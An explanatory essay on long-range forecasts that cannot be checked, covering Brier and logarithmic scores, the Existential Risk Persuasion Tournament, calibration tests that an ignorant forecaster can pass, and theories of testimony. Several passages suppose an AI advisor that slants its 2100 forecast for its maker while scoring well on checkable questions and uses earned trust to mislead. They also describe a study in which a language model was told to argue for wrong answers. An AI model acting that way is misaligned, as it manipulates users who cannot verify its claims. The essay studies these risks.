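# Norms for AI persuasion about long-range forecasts that cannot be checked

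## Forecasts that cannot be checked in time

An AI advisor is a conversational AI system that people consult for judgements or recommendations. Some of their questions are about events decades away, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100. The advisor's reasons can change a person's mind, but if the advisor is wrong, or is steering the person for somebody else's benefit, the person will not find out by waiting. Norms for AI persuasion about long-range forecasts try to separate rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which on most accounts bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning.

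### How forecasters keep score

A forecast is a claim about the future, and forecasters usually attach a number to it. The number is a credence, the probability that a person or system assigns to the claim. Resolution is the moment at which the outcome becomes known and somebody can score the forecast. The commonest score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

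Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's average score. If it rains on 70% of such days, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, while one who says 90% averages a worse 0.25. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) prove in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the average Brier score is best only when the stated probability equals the true one. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

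Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, and it is easy to fake. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anybody can look well calibrated by giving 50% to flips of a fair coin.

Some researchers doubt that a single number is the right format for a forecast. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die that has a star on one face and may have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and a single figure hides that spread. CSET holds that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. The objection is fair, but a range, like a single number, can only be tested against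 an outcome.

### Three ways to escape the score

A forecast is unverifiable, for a listener's purposes, when its outcome will come too late to guide them or will never be observed. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) both collect such cases. Together with Muehlhauser's, these cases fall into three groups.

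Some forecasts resolve too late for the listener to check them. A listener who is fifty in 2026 would be 124 in 2100, and so is very unlikely to see whether a forecast for that year was right. Other forecasts resolve within the listener's lifetime but after the decision they inform. A committee that must decide next month cannot wait for a forecast that resolves in 2035.

Other forecasts never resolve. The clearest example is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A government that adopts a policy gets no evidence about what would have happened without it. Comparing forecasts that assume the policy goes ahead with forecasts that assume it does not is little help. Srinivasan and colleagues note that expected mortality could be higher with a health measure than without it, simply because governments only manage to pass the measure when mortality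 is high.

Extinction by 2100 is the other case, and forecasts of it can be scored only if humanity survives. A forecaster who said 0% will therefore look right whenever anyone is left to check. Lehmann describes the same problem on a smaller scale. An adviser who is paid at the end of the quarter, and gets nothing if the firm goes bankrupt first, does best to report a zero risk of bankruptcy, whatever the real risk is.

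Vagueness is the third way a forecast can escape checking. Muehlhauser, who was studying old predictions for a grantmaking organisation, found one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score that without first deciding what counts as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to score. But even a precise forecast can be hard to score in practice. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the true figure disagreed substantially.

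Making a forecast more precise can also make it less informative. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters gave it 96%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them because the question defines the match by performance on graduate exams. But they think such a narrow definition tells a policymaker very little. A persuader can exploit this by keeping a claim too vague to be proved wrong, or by proving a narrow claim and letting the listener mistake it for a broad one.

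### What can move a credence before the outcome

Evidence can move a credence long before anything resolves. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is simplest in odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a credence of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a warning sign is three times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, seeing it raises the odds of catastrophe from 1:49 to 3:49, a credence of 3/52, or just under 6%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's credence, however alarming it sounds.

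The same arithmetic measures a disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposed views. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate records on short-range questions), put it at 0.12%. These are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. An advisor who tries to persuade a sceptic to make that move is asserting, openly or not, that the evidence is that strong, and the listener can dispute this today.

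Some long-range forecasts can be partly checked now or within a few years. A forecast about 2100 depends on premises about the present, such as what a cited experiment found or how fast some quantity has been growing, and a listener can look those up. It may also imply things about the next few years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch resolves in 2030. Lehmann observes that a proper score still gives forecasters an incentive to be honest when there is only a small chance of a check, because multiplying every expected reward by the same small probability does not change which answer has the highest expected reward.

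Early indicators vary greatly in how informative they are. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a good indicator needs both a likelihood ratio well away from 1 and a reasonable chance of occurring. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would dramatically raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 0.00001. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the estimate of that risk.

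In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) estimated how informative early indicators of AI risk are. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, turned the warning signs that came up into 75 precise questions, and asked eight superforecasters how far each answer would change their credence in extinction by 2100. From this they calculated the share of the uncertainty about extinction that each question could be expected to remove. Among the questions they compared with popular ones from forecasting sites, the most informative one due by 2030 was whether AI systems would effectively shut a sizeable part of some country's population out of its money, its elections or its housing. It could be expected to remove about 3.6% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. These percentages are rough, because they rest on very quick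 estimates by eight sceptical judges, but nothing in the results suggests that an answer in 2030 would come close to settling the matter. Early indicators can reveal an advisor's false premise or bad short-range guess, but they leave most of the long-range claim untested.

### Why rare events are hard even when they resolve

Even if the outcomes did arrive, it would take a surprising number of them to tell a good forecaster of rare events from a bad one. Suppose two forecasters answer a long run of independent, comparable questions, and one always says 6% while the other always says 1%. How many questions must resolve before the evidence favours the better forecaster by 20 to 1?

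Each resolved question gives a likelihood ratio between the two. Ratios from independent questions multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Serafini and colleagues use the same quantity, the difference between two logarithmic scores, to compare earthquake forecasts. The 6% and 1% figures are illustrative.

| Result of one question | Likelihood ratio, 6% against 1% | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
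| The event happens | 0.06 / 0.01 = 6 | +1.792 |
| The event does not happen | 0.94 / 0.99 = 0.949 | −0.052 |

If 6% is the true rate, the average gain per question for the 6% forecaster is

0.06 × 1.792 − 0.94 × 0.0518 = 0.0588

The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, and 2.996 / 0.0588 is about 51 questions. If 1% is the true rate, the evidence runs the other way and more slowly:

0.99 × 0.0518 − 0.01 × 1.792 = 0.0334

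and 2.996 / 0.0334 is about 90 questions. So the answer is roughly 50 to 90, depending on who is right, and these are averages. With 90 questions and a true rate of 6%, the evidence passes 20 to 1 only if at least five of the events happen, and the chance of that is about 63%.

A short run of forecasts can also favour the less accurate forecaster. If 20 events each have a 6% chance of happening, there is a 29% chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who said 1% then scores better than one who said 6%. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that this problem is general. When two people forecast the extremes of some quantity, the effective sample size is the number of extreme events, however many ordinary days there are. Ten thousand rounds of 99% forecasts therefore include little more than a hundred informative ones. When extreme events are scarce, the usual statistical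 test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of who is better. In Coelho's data on seven stock indices, 18.4% of the test's significant results in favour of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favour of the more cautious model.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. If the true probability is 6%, a forecaster who says 1% does worse by an average of only (0.06 − 0.01)² = 0.0025 Brier points per question, which random variation can easily hide. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scores for existential risks, because these are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities and give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens.

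Narayanan and Kapoor reach far larger numbers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first outscores the second would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Their set-up makes the difference especially hard to detect, because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred and chance differences between the sets of questions they answer outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation puts the logarithmic figure at around a hundred thousand. That is still large enough to support their conclusion that a forecaster can habitually overstate tiny risks without it showing in an ordinary track record.

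It may be possible to find fifty comparable questions about earthquakes or loan defaults, but there are none about human extinction. The closest substitutes are not very comparable, and they are not independent either, because a single surprise in AI can determine the answers to many questions about AI at once.

### The trustee's question

Suppose a trustee of a charitable foundation asks an AI advisor how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and whether the foundation should move a grant budget towards reducing that risk. The company that makes the advisor has a commercial stake in the answer. A high figure might lead to regulation the company would rather avoid, but it might also make the company's products look powerful and encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The trustee cannot easily tell whether the company would benefit more from a high figure or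 a low one.

The trustee can remove the vagueness by defining the outcome precisely. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, count extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The other two problems remain. The answer will come decades after the budget meeting, and if it is yes, hardly anyone will be alive to hold the advisor to account. The budget question is even harder to check, because it compares the world in which the money moves with the world in which it stays, and the trustee will see only one of them.

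Lehmann reviews methods for getting honest answers from people whose answers nobody can check, but these methods assume that those people do not care what happens to the information. An adviser who wants a particular decision has a separate reason to shade the answer, and Lehmann notes that such cases call for different methods. If one adviser tells the trustee 6% and another says 1%, both may argue fluently, and no event that the trustee will live to see is likely to discredit either of them. The trustee therefore needs some other way to detect a bad persuader.

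## Whether a track record can stand in for the outcome

If the outcome will come too late, the trustee could compare the advisers' track records instead. One adviser may have done well on the last fifty questions and the other badly. That helps the trustee decide whom to believe about 2100 only if people who disagree about the distant future also differ in how well they predict the near future, and if skill at near-term questions carries over to questions about 2100. The best evidence on both points comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

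### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023). The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But a reader's comment under that post counts 88 contributors to an estimate made only by superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

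The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. Next, superforecasters and experts joined separate teams, and everybody could revise. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two sides argued on an online platform and revised again. Finally, each merged team read other teams' forecasts and reasoning and gave its last answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

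The tournament's organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, explained the scheme in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on how well people's short-range forecasts scored under a proper scoring rule. No such bonus could work for the 2100 questions, so there they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, had asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction, but nobody could say which direction was right for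 2100.

These were the median estimates at the end:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.004% | almost the same |

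In the rows about AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in the relevant field. The two groups agreed in the last row, which covers asteroids, because asteroids have hit the Earth often enough for scientists to estimate a rate. They were far apart on AI, where no such rate exists. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates, since nobody knows how to estimate very small probabilities reliably. Members of the public gave far lower figures after the researchers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events.

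Neither group is a representative sample. The experts were volunteers willing to give four months to the project, and 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three other superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real, so selection may have raised the superforecasters' estimates too.

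### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported in 2023 that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Forecasts moved most clearly on extinction caused by AI by 2100. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6.

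Measured in odds, the two groups remained far apart. A typical superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to reach the typical expert's view at the start, and about 8 at the end. Both groups had also become less worried, so the superforecasters had moved away from the experts rather than toward them. Karger suspects that news from outside the tournament may have contributed, as public attention to AI safety was growing at the time. Dropout also makes the groups harder to compare, because a group's median can fall simply when its most worried members leave, and 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

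In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say it would be puzzling that so much paid argument achieved so little if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing score fell. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This is weak evidence, because people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive late would make the same forecasts. But the most worried people also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long range, which is harder to explain that way.

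Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies on a team of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, saw some excellent exchanges and some unproductive ones, including one in which an expert cited a philosopher's book of risk estimates and a superforecaster replied that this was one man's opinion.

A better format would probably have helped less than these complaints suggest. In the institute's later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 50 to 100 hours each on the exercise. Karger judged that they came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely converged. The two sides began about 25 percentage points apart, and learning the answer to the best question that could resolve by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by about one point.

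### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute used them to compare the two groups' accuracy. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields did almost equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So a track record can distinguish people who have studied a subject from people who have not, but this one does not show the trustee which of the two disagreeing groups is more accurate.

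The largest misses were about AI. Superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the results that AI systems achieved on three written benchmarks (21.4% vs. 9.3%, 25% vs. 7.2%, and 43.5% vs. 20.1%).

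These figures favour the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the strength of the evidence is much closer to one of these ratios than to 65 to 1.

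The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts had expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A trustee who chose an adviser by track record would have picked differently depending on whether the AI or the climate questions were resolved first.

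Individuals in both groups also failed to beat the very simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have slightly beaten predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Predicting each year that no catastrophe will happen is also a no-change forecast, and it scores well until a catastrophe happens.

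The institute then compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This null result is weaker than it sounds. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, and most participants were well informed, so their skill did not vary much. Both facts make a real correlation harder to detect. The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test.

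But there is also reason to expect little correlation however many questions resolve. Participants who were very worried about AI gave similar short-range forecasts to those who were not, so the likelihood ratio between their views stays close to 1 whatever happens. In the project with 22 people, the sceptics gave a 90% chance to AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to AI causing extinction or a comparably terrible collapse, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about when the danger would come. A benchmark result in 2025 can show who understood the pace of AI research, but it gives very little evidence about the timing of the danger.

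The groups' views can also change faster than their track records build up. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel again in April and May 2026, asking when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The definitions differ, so the dates don't measure how far either group's forecast moved, but the superforecasters are no longer the group that expects AI to arrive later. The dates also don't measure how likely extinction is, since people who agree on when AI will arrive can still disagree completely about what happens afterward.

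### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Direct tests of long-range accuracy are scarce because they require precise forecasts written down decades ago. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some from 1988 and 1997, covering the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Such things change slowly, so long-range forecasters have a fair chance of predicting them.

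Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This gives the trustee's proposal some support, because knowledge that helps people predict a topic over five years may also help over twenty-five.

The result is fragile, however, because a single event can decide who looks like the better long-range forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for imaginary histories and found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasters in the study could also start from a base rate, drawn from decades of earlier proliferation and border changes. There is no similar base rate for extinction caused by AI, and 2100 is about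 three times as far away as the study's longest forecasts reached.

### AI systems as forecasters

The trustee's adviser is an AI system, and AI systems now have good records on short-range questions. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year before that. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines.

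For a question that resolves in three months, a listener now has about as much reason to trust a good team of bots as a team of professionals. But no AI system of this kind has existed long enough for anyone to score its 25-year forecasts. Testing one on past events is also difficult. If a model was trained on text written up to 2026, that text includes accounts of what happened after 2001, so asking the model to forecast from 2001 partly tests recall.

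Some of the skills that win a summer forecasting tournament are also of little use for predicting 2100. In a tournament, a bot can read the day's news on hundreds of questions and revise its forecasts every few hours. A forecast made today about 2100 can't draw on news from the 2090s.

The record may also belong to a system other than the adviser. A team of ten bots tied with the professionals, but the trustee is talking to a single chat system, which its developer may replace within months. The bots' only incentive in the tournament was to score well, whereas the trustee's adviser comes from a company with a stake in the answer. The adviser could be accurate on every question that will be scored and still slant its answer about 2100 in the company's favor, and its record would not show the slant.

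### How to pass a test without knowing anything

A track record can mislead even when every outcome is known. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use only the past record and random numbers to pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

To see why randomness matters, suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the method is a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster will be badly calibrated for ever. The opponent can no longer do this if the forecaster picks between two numbers at random and the opponent has to choose the weather before the draw.

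Here is a simplified version of the method, close to a later proof of Foster's.

1. For every number the forecaster might announce, keep a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than the number implied. Suppose that the forecaster has said 30% on 100 days and it rained on 36 of them. The tally for 30% is +6.
2. Find two neighbouring numbers where the tally changes from positive to negative. There is always such a pair, or a number whose tally is zero, because the tally for 0% can never be negative and the tally for 100% can never be positive. Suppose that it rained on 37 of the 100 days when the forecaster said 40%, so the tally for 40% is −3.
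3. Announce one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. Here the forecaster says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3.

If it rains, a forecast of 30% makes the +6 worse by 0.7, while a forecast of 40% makes the −3 better by 0.6. Weighting each change by its probability and by the size of the existing error gives:

harm = 1/3 × 6 × 0.7 = 1.4, repair = 2/3 × 3 × 0.6 = 1.2

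If it stays dry, the roles swap:

harm = 2/3 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, repair = 1/3 × 6 × 0.3 = 0.6

The opponent gains almost nothing either way. The remaining 0.2 comes from the ten-point gap between the two numbers, and a finer scale shrinks it. Over a long run, the errors become a negligible share of the days, so a forecaster who has learned nothing about rain looks well calibrated.

Sandroni showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that, for a very wide class of tests, making the test stricter does not solve this problem. Take any pass-or-fail test that uses a finite run of forecasts and outcomes, and that somebody who knows the true probabilities would pass 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, they could pass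 95% of the time by announcing the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference who commits to a plan first in such a game, provided both sides can randomise. So the forecaster must have a randomised plan that passes 95% of the time against every opponent, and therefore against the real world.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to many tests with no fixed end date. They also found that there are tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but these must use predictions about situations that have not arisen, such as what the forecaster would say in 2030 if a particular treaty had collapsed by then. An ordinary track record lacks such predictions because it contains only the forecasts people made as events unfolded.

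Comparing forecasters with each other can help identify one who is calibrated but uninformed. A forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where it rains half the time is calibrated. So is a rival who correctly separates the days into some with an 80% chance of rain and others with a 20% chance. Sorting the days by the rival's forecasts shows that the first forecaster's 50% was far too low on the 80% days. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) build a test on this idea in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, comparing the probabilities each assigned to the actual outcomes will identify the informed one, unless their forecasts were nearly the same.

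Comparing advisers solves only part of the problem, because it works only if at least one of them is informed. If two ignorant advisers compete, one of them will still win. All of these tests also require observed outcomes.

These theorems imply that good calibration alone is poor evidence of knowledge, even if AI advisors don't randomise their forecasts. An evaluator using a short-range record should compare the advisor's results with those of others on the same questions.

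### Distrust needs feedback

Even an honest, informative track record is useless to a listener who never learns the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people notice that an AI advisor is bad. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

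Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned whether participants got this feedback. Its last conversation was also a much harder test for the model, which had to talk participants out of the correct answer they were most sure of. Their average confidence in that answer was 95%. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the model's answer in the last conversation.

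| Experiment | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. Trust in the AI also started high, before it had proved itself, and feedback mostly reduced trust in an advisor that had failed.

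People did not learn from feedback why the advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had watched the AI fail four times rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. A listener worried about manipulation needs to know which it was. The fourth experiment compared AI with human persuaders, always with feedback. An AI that had been right four times won 90% of the last conversations, compared with 55% for one that had been right twice. For human persuaders the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

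These were reasoning problems with agreed answers, not forecasts. The conversations were short, and most participants were psychology students. People may be more sceptical of a claim about 2100 than of one about physics. But a participant could in principle have worked out the answer to a physics question during the conversation, which nobody can do for a claim about 2100.

The third experiment also shows that learning of an AI advisor's good record can make people easier to mislead. Among people whose AI had been right four times, 67% of those who received feedback abandoned a correct answer when the AI argued for a false one, compared with 38% of those who received none. An AI advisor that earns a trustee's confidence on questions about next month could use that confidence to persuade the trustee on a question about 2100, where no feedback will correct a mistake.

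## Taking an AI's word about the future

A track record gives the trustee little reason to believe an AI advisor's figure for 2100. But people follow a stranger's directions to a hotel without asking for a track record, so perhaps the trustee could take the advisor's word. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which means believing something because someone said it, and they disagree about what makes it reasonable.

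### What entitles a listener to believe a speaker

David Hume thought that experience justifies trust in testimony, because people have repeatedly found that reports match the facts. This view is known as reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two versions. In the global version, a listener needs reason to think that people generally speak the truth. Critics reply that nobody has personally checked enough reports to know that, and that friends who are reliable about their own taste in music may be unreliable about politics. Elizabeth Fricker defends a local version, in which the listener needs reason to think that the particular speaker is reliable on the particular occasion.

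By Fricker's standard, the trustee could come to trust an AI advisor on some subjects by checking its arithmetic or comparing its summaries with the original reports. Neither check shows that the advisor is reliable about the chance of human extinction. Local reductionism also relies on listeners to notice when a speaker is insincere or doesn't know enough about the subject, and evidence from social psychology suggests that people are bad at this. It is even harder with a chat system, which can write as smoothly when it is guessing as when it has good evidence.

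Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, think that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to. Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Coady argued that nobody could work out what a community's words meant if its members' reports were mostly false. Burge argued that a person may accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

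Some of these arguments apply to AI better than others. Reid's relies on human nature, whereas an AI system's truthfulness depends on its training. Coady's is about reports in general, and speakers could be right about enough everyday matters to be understood while being badly wrong about 2100. Burge's principle might cover an AI adviser, but it stops applying once the listener has a good reason for doubt. The trustee has two: the company has a stake in the answer, and a second adviser estimates 1% instead of 6%. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that a default right to believe people doesn't help when two of them contradict each other, since the listener cannot believe both.

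The philosopher Jennifer Lackey offers a counterexample to non-reductionism in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what looks like English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report but also no reason to trust its writers, so believing it seems irrational. People who consult an AI advisor for the first time are in a similar position, although they soon gain some reasons from experience to trust it on ordinary subjects.

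Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think both camps overlook the relationship between speaker and listener. On their assurance view, telling people something means guaranteeing it to them, and the guarantee itself gives them a reason to believe it. They deny that this reason is evidence, because an assurance has to be given deliberately, whereas a fingerprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who knows as much about the speaker as the listener does seems to have equally good reason to believe the words, although the speaker guaranteed her nothing.

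Even if the assurance view survives that objection, it gives little reason to trust a claim about 2100. A guarantee is valuable because the guarantor will have to answer for it if it fails, and most people alive today will not be around then to hold the guarantor to it. Human forecasters have the same problem. But a speaker can answer today for some narrower claims, such as that the sources exist and that the speaker has not omitted known opposing evidence.

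### Whether an AI can testify

Most philosophers who write about testimony think only persons can give it. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) traces this view to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust, not just rely on to work. Fricker accordingly calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony".

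The best argument for excluding AI is about responsibility. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or the user, not the computer. Butlin and Viebahn make the related argument in *AI assertion* that a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and other agents can sanction it. A language model that has learned only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training may fix that, but the second requirement is harder to meet. A user can give an AI advisor a bad rating, but it is doubtful that this sanctions the advisor the way a ruined reputation sanctions a human expert.

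The best argument for counting AI statements as testimony starts with the listener. A trustee who reads "the risk is about 6%" understands a claim, and can ask what it rests on and dispute the answer, which nobody can do with a thermometer. Fricker herself accepts that people who discover that an announcement is automated may have as much reason to believe it as before. Cummins (2026) argues in *Can Machines Testify?* that restricting testimony to humans reflects an intuitive bias, not a requirement of testimony. Freiman suggests a separate category, AI-testimony, for statements that an AI system produces without direct human involvement and that strike the listener as similar to a human's. This category fits conversations with an AI advisor, but the fact that a statement sounds human is no reason to believe it.

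The dispute makes little difference to whether the trustee should believe the 6%. If the advisor is an instrument, the trustee should trust it only as far as somebody has tested it against known values, as a manufacturer tests a thermometer in ice water. There are no known values for 2100. If the advisor is a testifier, all three theories of testimony leave the trustee without good reason to accept the figure. The dispute matters more for who is to blame if the answer is misleading. Nobody can blame an instrument, so the company that built it would have to take responsibility.

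### Choosing between two experts

The trustee still has to choose between 6% and 1%. Goldman, who was thinking of human experts, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

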